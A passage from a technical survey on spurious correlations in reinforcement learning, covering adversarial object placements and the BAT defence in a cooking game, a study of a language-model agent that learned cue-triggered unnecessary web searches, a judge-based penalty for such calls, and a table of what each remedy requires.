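Playing the game in every arrangement would take too long, so the attack records ordinary games and uses the policy's gradient to estimate how much each object would reduce the probability of the actions the policy took. This is closer to the divergence in the max-min methods than to a direct search for low reward. The defence, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), first trains the policy to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one, so that it can still earn some reward. It then continues ordinary reinforcement learning from a mixture of normal, random and adversarial starting states.

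These averages over six kitchen layouts were calculated from Wang and Liu's results. All the methods in the table train one policy by self-play.

| Method | Normal start | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, no defence | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, a defence against small input changes | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning from varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

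Even random objects reduced the undefended policy's score by almost 90%. RADIAL, which trains against tiny changes to the input, helped little and lowered the normal score. A policy trained from the same set of starting states as BAT, but without the first stage, also has most of BAT's advantage under attack. That set mixes random and adversarial arrangements, so the table does not show how much the adversary contributed beyond the effect of varying the starting states.

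The failures also differ from CoinRun's. Wang and Liu observe that their changes mostly make agents lose competence rather than competently pursue a different goal. A misplaced onion probably puts the network in an unfamiliar state. Varied training data can repair this weakness, but the weakness need not involve any feature that predicted reward in training. The study therefore supports training on altered states more than any method for removing spurious features.

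### A cue that triggers an unnecessary search

Spurious correlations can also affect decisions that the reward does not measure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied this in a language-model agent that can search the web or run Python code before answering. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from Python. In each run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions, then tested the agent on mathematics questions with and without the cue.

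The table gives the search rate, in per cent, on two sets of mathematics questions. The last column for each set shows the rate with the cue present after training with a penalty on unnecessary tool calls.

| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | DeepMath, cue and penalty | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue | GSM8K, cue and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label imitating a web-index entry | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40.1 | 0.2 |
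| An instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| A label reading "reference" | 1.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 21.3 | 0.1 |

The web-index label on GSM8K had the largest effect, 39.2 percentage points. Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in agents trained on the same questions without cues, so the training correlation explains most of the effect.

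An unnecessary search often leaves the answer correct. The web-index label lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 84.4% to 83.0%, although the instruction about tags lowered it from 93.4% to 81.6%. A reward for the final answer gives a correct answer the same score with or without a pointless search. An adversary that chose questions by regret would also miss the problem, because regret under that reward is zero whenever the answer is right.

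In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues put programming cues on the mathematics questions, but this did little to make the agents run Python unnecessarily on factual ones. Their explanation is that an agent forms such a shortcut only with a tool it has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues on the factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, far less than cues that suggested looking something up.

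Yang and colleagues also varied how consistently the tag instruction went with factual questions. When 80% of the training questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. They trained each condition only once, for 30 steps, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% could partly reflect chance. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Neither result gives a general threshold.

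A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, determines the penalty in the table by judging from the question and each tool call whether the tool was necessary. A correct answer earns 1, and each unnecessary call subtracts 0.5. A correct answer with one unnecessary search therefore scores 0.5, so training can now distinguish it from a correct answer without one. Accuracy on mathematics stayed about the same or improved.

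The penalty almost eliminated searching on mathematics questions, with or without a cue. The published results for the penalty cover only mathematics, so they do not show whether the agent had stopped searching altogether or still searched when a factual question required it. A test on factual questions with the cue removed would help settle this.

The cue is only a piece of text, so a designer who knew about it could remove it or spread it evenly over both kinds of question. Group-robust training, a method from supervised learning, minimises the loss on the worst-performing group of examples instead of the average loss. It would need every question to be labelled by subject and cue, and it would need some mathematics questions with the cue, which the main experiment did not include. The judge needs neither the labels nor those questions, but its mistakes about which calls are necessary become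 part of the reward.

### What each remedy must be given

An image adversary needs a rule for what counts as style. The methods in this section replace that rule with other information, which is easier to get for some tasks than for others. For example, a game developer can usually generate new levels, but a hospital with only past records cannot test arbitrary treatments.

| Correlation | Remedy | What the designer must supply |
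|---|---|---|
| The coin and the end of the level | Move the coin in some training levels | Knowledge that position is the problem, and levels with the coin elsewhere |
| A wrong goal that matches the right one in most levels | Minimax regret | A range of levels that includes some where the goals differ, a correct reward in them, and a good estimate of the best return |
| Two parts of the state that agree on the agent's usual route | Advantages without normalisation | Returns that reflect the full state, and some visits off the usual route |
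| Two parts of the state with a hidden common cause | Worst case over the causal structure | Separate variables for the two parts, and a simulator or causal model for new combinations |
| Behaviour that depends on the usual arrangement of objects | BAT | A list of permitted changes, and a simulator that can start from them |
| A text cue and a tool | Penalty for unnecessary calls | A judge that can tell when the tool is necessary |
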